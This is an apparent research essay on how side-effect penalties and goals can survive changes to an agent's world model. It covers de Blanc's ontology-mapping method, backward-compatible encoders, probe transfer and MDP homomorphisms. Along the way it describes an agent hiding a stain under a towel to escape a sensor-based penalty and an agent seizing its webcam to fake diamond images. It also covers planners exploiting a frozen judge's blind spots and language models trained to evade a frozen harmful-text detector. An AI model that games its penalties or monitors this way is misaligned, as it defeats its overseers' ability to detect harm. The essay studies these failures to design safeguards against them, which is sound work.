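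De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, accepts that goals defined on an agent's inputs avoid the crisis, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same when the agent's theory changes. AIXI, for example, aims to maximize the values in its reward channel. De Blanc still finds this approach unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is "only a proxy" for that. The signal also comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

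In the rug example, the robot could cross the rug in 8 steps and use one more to drop a clean towel over the mark. The picture then shows no brown, so no penalty applies and the plan's total is 9, less than the 11 steps of the detour. If the penalty were on the rug itself, the same plan would have totaled 14.

Motor commands are harder to fake, because the robot issues them itself. But a penalty on commands, like the learned penalty on pushing, ignores the result of the movement.

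### A frozen copy of the old model as judge

A frozen model comes closer than the sensors to what the owners care about, because it has a variable for dirt and not just a picture. In an online discussion of ontological crises, one commenter suggested permanently anchoring an agent to its first ontology, so that it could build whatever models it needed but assign value only in terms of its original concepts. Another commenter thought people already do something like this.

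Designers could build such an agent by dividing the work between the two models:

1. For each candidate plan, the new model predicts the observations that the robot's sensors would deliver.
2. The frozen old model takes those observations as input, as if they were real, and computes the values of its own features, including "rug dirty".
3. The two models repeat these steps for the baseline, in which the robot does nothing.
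4. The planner compares the two sets of old features and adds the penalty to the cost of the plan.

If *f* is the old model's function from observations to features, *o* the observations predicted for a plan π and *o*′ those predicted for doing nothing, then

$$\text{cost}(\pi) = \text{steps}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(o),\, f(o')\big)\big]$$

The expectation 𝔼 averages over the outcomes that are possible under the new model. The designers can keep the old *d* and λ, and the baseline improves with the new model's predictions. The designers also don't need to construct a map between the two ontologies, as de Blanc set out to do, because the observations connect them.

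The robot's route under the sofa shows the drawback of this convenience. The new model predicts soil on 8 hidden patches, but it also predicts that the camera will never photograph them, so the old model computes "clean" and the robot takes the 9-step route. By freezing the model, the designers have decided, without asking the owners, that hidden stains don't count.

Changing the sensors can stop the arrangement from working at all. De Blanc assumes that an agent's body fixes its sets of sensor and motor symbols, and he leaves the problem of replaced sensors to others. If the owners fit a camera that measures depth instead of color, *f* has no rule for its images. The new model could predict what the discarded camera would have shown, and the old model could use that prediction. But the robot could never check the prediction against a real picture, so it would lose the main advantage of a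 penalty tied to sensors.

Even if the camera stays the same, the old model can misread its pictures. The model's designers fitted *f* to scenes that the old robot encountered, and a better planner takes the robot into other scenes. A clean, wet rug may look dark enough to count as dirty, and pale dust may not count at all. In *AI Ontology Crises* (2011), Armstrong ranked the goals an agent could have after an ontology crisis. He considered a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added more dangerous than a completely scrambled goal that the agent can still act on, because people would find the noisy goal harder to notice. An old model that is right in familiar rooms and wrong in new ones adds this kind of noise to the penalty.

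Some harms don't change the old model's features, however accurate the predicted pictures are. Suppose the new model includes some chemistry and predicts that a cleaning spray will make the rug fall apart within a year. The old model has no variable for fiber strength, and the predicted pictures show a spotless rug. The penalty depends only on the old features, so it leaves out this damage, and learning more about what damages rugs would not make the robot more careful with them.

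Planning makes these errors more frequent, because the planner favors plans that the old model wrongly rates as harmless. Suppose the old model independently fails to register the dirt for 1 in 100 routes that dirty the rug. A test on random routes of this kind would put its accuracy at 99%. If the robot then compares 1,000 short routes over the rug, the old model will classify about ten of them as clean. The planner picks the route with the lowest score, so it will choose one of those, which score 8, over the detour, which scores 11. The chance that the old model misses none of the 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. This can happen without the robot intending any deception. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives related evidence from language models. Models trained against a frozen detector of harmful text learned to satisfy it while still producing such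 text, but updating the detectors during training did reduce the harm.

### An agent that never leaves its ontology

A reader who commented on Armstrong's ranking argued that an agent cannot have an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense if its designers specify its prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence) and state its goal in the same terms. Like AIXI, such an agent only moves probability among hypotheses it already has, so it can never abandon its ontology.

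If no hypothesis in the prior fits the evidence, the agent becomes increasingly confused. If the prior is rich enough, the agent finds a hypothesis within the old ontology that reproduces the new theory's predictions. In both cases the goal still applies unchanged, though it may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended. De Blanc's agent instead switches explicitly from one ontology to another. The same reader thought it unlikely that anyone would build an agent with a prior and a goal defined over a single ontology.

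A side-effect penalty could fail in such an agent without any visible fault. Suppose the robot's permanent ontology contains "rug dirty" and many unnamed memory variables. As the robot learns about soil, it could use 100 of the unnamed variables to record the patches and predict what the camera will show. "Rug dirty" would still be in the model with its penalty of 5, but it would no longer help predict anything, and no action would change it. A software check for missing variables would find no problem. The argument therefore explains why a fixed ontology keeps a penalty well defined, but it gives no reason to expect the penalty to keep protecting the rug.

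### Training new models to suit old classifiers

Designers can also let the model change but restrict how it changes, so that a classifier fitted to the old features still works on the new ones. The nearest engineering evidence comes from *backward-compatible representation learning*, which deals with upgrading search systems. In an image-search system, a network called an *encoder* turns each picture into a vector (a list of numbers). The system stores these vectors and answers a query by finding the nearest ones. A new encoder's vectors usually aren't comparable with the stored ones, and re-encoding millions of pictures takes a lot of computation. Similarly, a penalty fitted to old features may not work on new ones. These experiments include no side-effect penalty or planning agent, so they provide evidence about changed features but not about a planner's search for errors.

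Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, formalized the problem and proposed training the new encoder partly against the old classifier. If *w* stands for the encoder's weights, *c* for those of its new classifier and *c*_old for those of the frozen old one, the training minimizes

$$L(c, w) + \eta\, L(c_{\text{old}}, w)$$

where *L* is the usual classification error and η sets how much the old classifier counts. The old encoder in their main experiment had learned from half the people in a collection of celebrity photographs, and the new one learned from all of them. In a face search, the old system identified 59.34% of the people correctly. New queries from an independently trained encoder found 0.0% among the old vectors, and the compatible encoder found 67.23%. Re-encoding everything with the independent encoder gave 76.88%.

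Simply training the new encoder to keep its vectors close to the old ones raised the result only to 0.50%. Compatible training also failed for two new encoders, which searched the old vectors less accurately than the old encoder did. One could not output negative numbers, and the other used a training loss very different from the old encoder's.

*λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) improves on these results. The method leaves the new encoder unchanged and learns a separate transformation of its vectors into the old space. A strictly orthogonal transformation, which only rotates or reflects the vectors, would preserve all their distances and angles but could not adapt to new data, so the method lets the transformation depart from orthogonality to a limited degree.

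*RELAY* (Wang, Qin and Zhang, 2026) includes that transformation in a comparison of three upgrades. Its own method first trains the new query encoder on the old vectors, then freezes it and trains the new picture encoder to match. The table gives the percentage of text queries for which the right picture came first, with the pictures still encoded by the old system. CLIP and Qwen are families of models that encode both text and pictures.

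| Upgrade | Old system | New encoder, no constraint | New encoder with near-orthogonal map | RELAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, trained further | 61.05 | 67.45 | 67.36 | 71.28 |
| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.09 | 0.06 | 52.14 | 59.74 |
| Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B | 61.05 | 0.03 | 66.68 | 69.71 |

The column without a constraint matters most for penalties. Without any training for compatibility, the new encoder's queries worked with the old vectors when it started from the old encoder's network, but almost none did when it started from a different one, even a larger Qwen model from the same family. A penalty on learned features may therefore stay valid through many rounds of further training and then fail completely when a developer changes the underlying model.

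Lindner and colleagues' objection to limits on an agent's predictions would apply here if compatibility made the new model much worse, but in this task it made it only slightly worse. Once new vectors had replaced all the old ones and the query encoder had been trained one last time, RELAY came within 0.97 percentage points of an encoder pair trained without the compatibility constraint.

Mixing old and new features caused a different problem. During the upgrade from CLIP, one earlier method's accuracy fell from 61.27% to 13.81% after the system re-encoded only a tenth of the pictures. One version's scores tended to be larger, so its pictures displaced correct ones from the other version. When Wang and colleagues put the two sets of scores on a common scale, accuracy returned to 61.42%. A penalty that adds up deviations in old and new features would need a similar adjustment, or one set of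 features could dominate the total.

Compatibility has been much harder to maintain over many upgrades. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained sequences of image encoders from scratch, adding new classes of object each time. They counted a pair of versions as compatible if the newer one searched the older one's vectors more accurately than the older one did. Most methods passed this test over a single update. With 50 versions, four methods that tie a new encoder to its predecessor were compatible in at most 1% of pairs. The best method, which used each model's centered predicted class probabilities as its vectors, reached 39%. It aligned every version with the same set of class labels rather than with the previous version. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because small misalignments accumulate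 when each version only has to match the last. Armstrong's advice to check every upgrade against the original training cases guards against a similar accumulation.

*A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about using a common reference. All the encoders learn against one fixed classifier, whose class directions are equally far apart and include spare ones for future classes. The theorem assumes that the network can place its vectors freely and that each class becomes more tightly clustered after an update. Under these assumptions, an input's new vector is, on average, at least as close to the old vectors of its own class as its old vector was, and at least as far from those of other classes.

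For a penalty, designers would have to reserve a direction for each protected variable before training the first version, including variables they hadn't yet thought of. A guarantee about averages also allows individual exceptions, which a planner could find. In the 50-version test, an earlier method with the same kind of fixed classifier was compatible in only 11% of pairs. This result is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns average distances under its assumptions, while the test measured search accuracy and included classes the early versions had never encountered.

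The experiment closest to a penalty on learned features concerns harmful requests to language models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat version. The classifiers' training set pairs requests that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

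In the successors, the direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old classifiers still worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability of scoring a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A linear classifier measures position along a single direction, so if the gap between the two groups turns by an angle θ, a share cos θ of it remains along the old direction. At 35 degrees, that share is 0.82. In the successors that had learned from written reasoning, the old classifiers kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation.

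All these successors came from the model the classifier was trained on, as in the upgrade where unconstrained encoders remained compatible. Tsatsos cites earlier work on deliberately backdoored models, where detectors transferred between models with the same base but not to models with a different base.

On a second set of requests, the classifiers also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to how harmful a request sounded. A similar fault in a penalty's "rug dirty" classifier could make a robot keep avoiding clean brown rugs, even after an upgrade that preserved the classifier perfectly.

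## Translating the penalty with a map between the two models

If the penalty has to work inside the new model, someone must translate it. Armstrong's definition of a refactoring assumes that a map from new situations to old ones already exists. De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a way to compute such a map from the two models alone. He wrote about goals, but the method applies unchanged to a penalty, which is a utility function with a minus sign.

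### How the map is built

De Blanc uses *finite state models*, each with *n* hidden states. At each time step the agent issues a motor symbol, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each motor symbol *x*, an *n* × *n* matrix *T*ˣ gives the transition probabilities, where column *j* is the distribution over next states when the current state is *j*. If there are *s* sensor symbols, an *s* × *n* matrix *A* gives the probability of each symbol in each state. Below, the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

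The map φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, so it is an *n*₀ × *n*₁ matrix whose columns sum to 1. If the row vector *u* lists the old utilities, then *u*φ lists the new ones. Each new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns to the old states for that new state.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model using the old one, the agent translates its state with φ, applies the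 old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The product φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should therefore be close to *T*₁ˣ, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models should also predict the same sensor readings, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀.

He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares an approximate distribution *Q* with a true one *P*:

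$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree and infinite when *Q* rules out something that *P* allows. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns, treating each model's own matrix as true and the translated one as the approximation. The best pair of maps minimizes

$$\sum_x D_{KL}\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi\big)+D_{KL}\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi\big)+\sum_x D_{KL}\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}\big)+D_{KL}\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}\big)$$

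This corrects the formula in the paper, which has φ⁻¹*A*₀φ and φ*A*₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. Those products are generally undefined. For example, *A*₀φ has one row for each sensor symbol, but φ⁻¹ can multiply only a matrix with one row for each old state. Sensor readings also need no translation, because both models use the same symbols. The paper's text describes the sensor terms as they appear here.

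In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which gives a different result when *P* and *Q* trade places. The total score is still symmetric, because exchanging the two models along with the two maps only reorders its terms. The divergence is infinite when a map rules out something that happens, so it favors maps that hedge, and those maps produce fractional penalties.

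### Four squares become five

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. In the old transition matrix for stepping right, each column has a single 1, marking the square where the agent ends up: square 2 from square 1, square 3 from square 2, and square 4 from square 3 or 4. In the old sensor matrix, squares 2 and 3 have identical columns, because the agent can't tell them apart by looking.

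The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The new matrices follow the same pattern, with three middle squares that all look alike. De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The best of ten runs gave this φ, in which each column shows how one new square translates into old ones:

| φ | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
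|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same run gave this map in the other direction:

| φ⁻¹ | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

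The new end squares map to the old end squares, new square 2 maps to old square 2, and new square 4 maps to old square 3. The new middle square is split almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3. The old goal was (0, 0, 0, 1), and multiplying it by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

The simulation is approximate. Suppose the agent is on new square 1 and steps right. In the old model, this step takes it from old square 1 to old square 2, which φ⁻¹ translates to new square 2 with probability 0.715. The correct probability is 1, so this column adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the score.

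De Blanc observes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original. This holds for the ends and holds fairly well for new squares 2 and 4, which return to themselves with probability 0.715. The method preserves the least about the middle square, which the old model lacked. That square returns to itself with probability only 0.276, and each of its two neighbors is a more likely result.

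### A penalty on the second square

The goal was easy to translate because the right end has a sensor reading of its own. Now suppose that a rug lies on old square 2, and that the agent pays a penalty of *c* each time it steps onto that square. The old penalties are (0, *c*, 0, 0), and multiplying by φ gives

$$(0,\ c,\ 0.503c,\ 0,\ 0)$$

New square 2 carries the full penalty and new square 3 about half of it.

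Suppose *c* is 5 and steps themselves don't reduce the reward (these values and the rewards below are invented). An agent at the left end will receive a reward of 6 if it reaches the right end. In the old model the penalty for the trip is 5, so the agent goes. In the new model the penalty for the same trip is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, so the agent stays. If the rug covers only new square 2, the extra 2.5 prevents a trip that the owners would have accepted.

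If the rug also covers new square 3, the half-penalty is too small rather than too large. An agent at the right end is offered a reward of 4 to fetch something from square 3. It still gains 1.5 after the half-penalty, so it steps on the rug, although the full penalty would have kept it away. The half-penalty fails to protect square 3 whenever the reward is between 2.5 and 5.

The 0.503 comes from fitting two descriptions of a corridor. It doesn't measure any belief about where the rug is, so the half-penalty can't be defended as an expected value based on a 50% chance that new square 3 is the old square 2. The agent could learn everything about how the corridor works without moving the 0.503 toward 0 or 1, but it could find out where the rug is by asking the owners.

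A planner with hard constraints, like the office robot that treats some features as locked, needs a yes or no instead of a fraction. It could lock every new square that φ links mainly to a protected old one. It would then lock new square 3 if the rug was on old square 2, because 0.503 is more than half, but not if the rug was on old square 3, because 0.496 is less than half. The corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of this map would have the same score. The random starting values of the search would then determine which squares the agent avoids.

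When a penalty compares the actual state with a baseline, translating the two states separately can also penalize an agent for doing nothing. Suppose the penalty is 5 whenever the agent's square differs from its baseline square. If the agent does nothing on new square 3, its actual and baseline squares are the same. But φ translates each one independently to old square 2 or old square 3, with nearly equal probability, so the results differ about half the time and the expected penalty is about 2.5. Designers can avoid this by directly comparing the two distributions over old squares, which are identical here.

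### Matching behavior is not matching importance

The score doesn't use the utility function. The method matches states by how they behave and what the sensors show, so it can't distinguish two objects that behave alike, even if people care about only one of them.

Suppose a robot works in two rooms that look the same, with an heirloom rug in room A and a cheap mat in room B. The robot can change rooms or push its box. Pushing the box dirties the floor covering in the current room, and the robot's camera shows whether that covering is dirty. The new model has the same structure as the old one, so the correct map has a score of zero. A map that exchanges the two rooms also has a score of zero, because pushing, changing rooms and the camera work the same way in both. The two maps are equally good under de Blanc's requirement that labels be irrelevant. The robot knows that it starts in room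 A, but the score doesn't depend on the starting state. If hill climbing finds the exchanged map, the robot protects the mat and dirties the heirloom rug freely.

A small difference between the rooms would hardly help. Suppose glare from a window appears in 11% of the camera's pictures in room A and 10% of those in room B. The correct map still scores zero, and the exchanged map now scores about 0.009, summed over the eight states of each model and both directions. In the corridor, a single imperfect prediction added 0.34. If the new model also differed from the old one in other ways, a trivial improvement elsewhere could outweigh the 0.009 and move the penalty to the wrong rug. This could happen as easily with a penalty of 5 million as with one of 5, because the score doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Designers could reduce the risk by fixing some matches in advance, such as the starting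 state, or by using the raw training records that Armstrong recommends keeping.

The requirement that each model simulate the other rules out some bad maps. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, an online essay on translating between ontologies, describes a translation that only has to agree with the old model's dynamics. Such a translation can simulate a world that is easy to predict and unrelated to the real one. For example, dirt on the rug never comes off by itself, so a map that labels the rug dirty in every new state agrees perfectly with the old dynamics. A stepwise penalty for dirtying the rug would then always be zero, because the rug would never count as clean. De Blanc's score for this map is infinite, because the new model, translated this way, can't reproduce a clean rug that stays clean.

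### The limits de Blanc gives

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. Even if each of the rug's 100 patches could only be clean or dirty, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and φ would need a column for each. Hill climbing found several local optima even in the corridor, where a map has only 20 entries, so the best of ten runs may not be the best possible map.

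The method also covers only finite models with the same sensors, motors and time steps. De Blanc leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths and large structured ontologies to others. He imagines programmers writing the utility function for one ontology they understand, and software translating it into every other ontology in a specified family before the agent starts running. An agent that invents an ontology outside that family would have no translation ready.

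He also asks whether uncertainty about which model is right should be separate from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model, as it is in his method. One could instead build a single large model, assign utilities to some of its states and have the agent generalize to the rest, but that generalization would then have to perform the function of φ. One participant in the online discussion considered any search for specific algorithms premature, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The corridor gives that view some support, because it is the paper's only test and its one goal is on a square that the sensors identify.

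### Homomorphisms of decision processes

Other work on maps between models, some of it older than de Blanc's paper, gives the guarantees that his method lacks, and it does so by bringing in the reward. A *homomorphism* between Markov decision processes is a map that preserves both rewards and transition probabilities. Let φ now send each new state *s* to a single old state, and let hats mark the old model. Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, defines a homomorphism by two conditions, which for finite models are

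$$\hat r(\varphi(s),a)=r(s,a),\qquad \sum_{s'':\,\varphi(s'')=\hat s'}P(s''\mid s,a)=\hat P(\hat s'\mid \varphi(s),a)$$

together with the requirement that φ reach every old state. Under these conditions, Zhang proves, a policy written for the old model earns the same total discounted reward when the agent follows it in the new one. The best achievable total is also the same. Researchers mostly use such maps to save work. In *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), for instance, which builds on theory that Ravindran and Barto published in 2001 and 2004, the agent learns in a smaller decision process and carries the policy back to the full one without losing optimality.

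The first condition is the problem for a penalty, because it requires the penalty to have the right value already in every new state, which is what the designers wanted to find out. *ASPECT* (2026), which transfers policies between tasks with a language-conditioned map, proves a similar result and also assumes equal rewards. Designers can satisfy the condition by definition if they give each new state the penalty of the old state it maps to. The theorem then guarantees that the translated penalty adds up over time as the old one did. It doesn't guarantee that the map sends dirty rugs to "dirty", and even the map that swaps the two rooms is a perfect homomorphism.

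The conditions are also so strict that no homomorphism exists even between the two corridors. The new left end would have to map to the old left end, and each step right would have to move one square in both models, so new squares 4 and 5 would both map to old square 4. But a step left from new square 5 leads to new square 4, which also maps to old square 4, while in the old model a step left from square 4 leads to square 3. An exact homomorphism requires that the new model never contradict the old one, and an agent usually changes its model because the old one was wrong.

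Zhang also gives a bound for approximate maps. If rewards differ by at most ε*ᵣ* and transition probabilities by at most ε*ₚ*, the total reward of any translated policy differs by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_r+\gamma V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and *V*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible total. With a penalty of at most 5 per step and γ = 0.9, *V*ₘₐₓ is 50. Even if the penalty carries over perfectly, an ε*ₚ* of 0.01, which corresponds to misplacing half a percent of the probability at each step, allows an error of 4.5 in the total. That is almost a whole dirtied rug. Approximate homomorphisms, as *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) points out, allow only small deviations from strict equality and can't relate very different models, so they offer little when a new model replaces the old features outright.

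Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call exact homomorphisms too restrictive for many practical uses and propose a weaker condition in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*. Their map, like de Blanc's, assigns a probability distribution to each state. In de Blanc's notation, the condition for a given policy is φ*T*₁ = *T*₀φ, meaning that taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first. If it holds, the long-run value of the translated penalty equals the translated long-run value of the old penalty. Zhao and colleagues use this result to shrink models, but the algebra doesn't depend on which model is larger.

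The reported corridor map fails this test for an agent that always steps right. From new square 3, stepping and then translating gives old square 3, but translating and then stepping gives old square 3 or 4 with about equal probability. The translated value predicts one full penalty for the trip from the left end, but the agent in the new model incurs one and a half. A designer could therefore have detected the spurious half-penalty without knowing where the rug was. When the condition fails, Zhao and colleagues compute the closest fit by least squares and bound the resulting error.

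### Measuring distance by reward

A *bisimulation metric* gives a distance between states instead of a verdict on a whole map. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define it for states *s* and *s*′ of two different models:

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_1\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_2(\cdot\mid s',a);\,d\big)\Big\}$$

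*W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Two states are thus close if they give similar rewards now and lead to states that are also close. Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable total rewards from two states differ by no more than the distance between the states. They also bound the loss from using one model's policy in the other. In 100 random trials at each of nine discount factors, their measure consistently bounded this loss, while an earlier measure failed to do so.

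The metric has the opposite weakness to de Blanc's score. If both rewards are zero everywhere, the distance between any two states is zero, however differently they behave. Designers need the new model's penalty to compute the metric, so they can't use it to find where that penalty belongs. They can use it to check a proposed translation, for example by comparing the translated penalties with ones that people have assigned by hand to some of the new states.

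Tao and colleagues prove a triangle inequality across models, which could also help with repeated upgrades. The distance from the first model to the third is at most the sum of the distances for the two upgrades. Ten upgrades with distances of at most 0.5 each can therefore shift the best achievable total by at most 5, which is one full penalty in the rug example. This limits accumulated error in the totals, but it doesn't reveal the ambiguity that an intermediate model could hide, a problem Armstrong found.

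### Maps that preserve the effects of interventions

*Causal abstraction* requires a coarse model to predict the effects of interventions correctly. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome should give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) explains that when the error between these two results is zero, using the coarse model loses no predictive accuracy.

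A coarse model can make accurate predictions after translation and still get the reward wrong. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) measure these two errors separately. The first is the mismatch between intervening before translating and translating before intervening. The second is how far the translation distorts the reward. Suppose a translation records every penalty of 5 as 1, and the coarse model predicts those 1s correctly. The mismatch is zero, but the reward is off by 4. They need both errors to decide which actions they can safely discard after trying them in the coarse model. In their experiment, a planner chose which community to lock down in a simulated epidemic. Twenty trials in a model with larger communities reduced the planner's losses over 100 rounds in the detailed model, provided it discarded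 poor options strictly enough.

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a coarse model around the outcome that matters. In its example, an electric taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The method first computes how likely each state is to lead to an empty battery. It then finds minimal sets of conditions on the state variables that guarantee a good or bad result, and merges states that share the same conditions. On several standard benchmarks, the resulting small models still gave nearly optimal policies.

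A designer could use this approach when an agent simplifies its model to save memory, by naming "rug dirty" as the property to preserve. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) defines an exact abstraction as one that merges only states with the same rewards and transitions, which provides a simpler safeguard. If the penalty counts as part of the reward, an exact abstraction can't merge clean and dirty states that receive different penalties. Both safeguards need a detailed model in which someone can already identify the dirt. Schmidt and colleagues' approach also requires analyzing that whole model first, which takes a lot of computation, although conditions found in a small version often carry over to a larger one.

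When the new model is a neural network, its variables have no labels, so researchers must search for a map between its internal activity and named variables. They test a candidate map by copying a variable's value from one input into the network's processing of another and checking whether the output changes as expected. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network passes this test for any algorithm. They found maps with perfect scores even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

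Restricting the search to simple maps doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can pass the test by joining two unrelated directions in a network's activity, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. In one language model, they found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. In another model, they found a map for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. When they deleted the two dimensions it used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which strongly suggests that the model was not using them to add.

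A map for "rug dirty" could pass the test in the same way. One direction might separate pictures of dirty rugs from pictures of clean ones, and another might make the robot turn aside. Swapping values along the combined direction would change the robot's route as the designers expected, even if the robot's own planning never connected the two directions. Sutter and colleagues conclude that passing the test is necessary for a faithful match but not sufficient. They detected false matches by plotting how the output changed across the two dimensions. In these cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. The two directions could line up when the feature was genuine, as with the grammatical number of the subject.

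## Finding the protected variable inside the new model

The methods described so far all use the old model, either for evaluation or as one end of a map between models. Designers could instead search each new model for the variable they want to protect. This requires solving *ontology identification*, the problem of tying a goal to the same external facts however the agent comes to represent them.

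### The diamond maximizer

Discussions of this problem often start with the diamond maximizer, an imaginary agent that aims to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Its designers define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example removes most other difficulties, because the goal seems precise and the agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals.

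The designers might start from AIXI, whose hypotheses are computer programs. A program that correctly predicts AIXI's webcam images may represent the world in any format, and there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in it. The designers can interpret only the program's output, the predicted images. If they reward images of diamonds, the agent gets the most reward by taking over the webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds.

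They could then restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes made of classical atoms, in which every carbon atom is an object of type 6. The program can count diamond by looking for type-6 objects bound to four other type-6 objects. This stops working when the agent sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, which no universe of indivisible atoms directly explains. The simplest hypothesis left is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, built from those atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond outside this computer and would place no value on diamonds in our world. A penalty for destroying diamonds would fail in a way that is harder to notice. The agent could grind up a real diamond without penalty, because in its model the stone contains no type-6 objects.

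After seeing the same experiments, people would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and go on counting diamonds. That seems like common sense, but designers need a rule that produces it. De Blanc's map is one attempt, but it covers only small finite models. Redefining carbon also requires a choice, because the old definition doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. People face a harder version of this choice when they learn that minds have parts and ask how much to value a chimpanzee, which has some of the parts that make up a person.

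Another remedy is to make the agent write its hypotheses in a language that designers can read, such as networks of causes and effects. The goal could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. However, the best network might have no natural variable for the environment and might simulate another program that has one. A very advanced agent might also conclude that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it. The cause of the pictures would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.

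Designers could also describe the structure they want to find and search for it again whenever the model changes. For diamond, they might look for things made of six X's, six Y's and six Z's, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This approach comes closest to what a side-effect penalty needs, but dirt is harder to describe than diamond. A definition limited to what arrives on shoes and wheels would leave out spilled coffee, and one that covered anything that discolors the fibers would count sunlight as dirt.

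When the search finds several matches, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. But it would first have to find the programmers in its new model. A definition of "programmer" in terms of carbon atoms would fail in the same way as the definition of diamond.

The example uses new physics because that is easy to follow, but an agent is likely to meet the problem much earlier, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds or rugs is enough to cause it.

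### Rescuing a concept from a mistaken theory

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, proposes that when something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value the second thing as they valued the first. Its example is a species that values warmth and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could conclude that heat doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or value the motion, since that is what heat is.

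The article favors valuing the motion but accepts that both positions are consistent. An agent that has dropped warmth from its values has no reason to want it back, so the argument for valuing the motion by default appeals to people who haven't yet decided. A robot whose side-effect penalty has become zero everywhere is also consistent, so it can't be expected to detect the loss through an internal contradiction.

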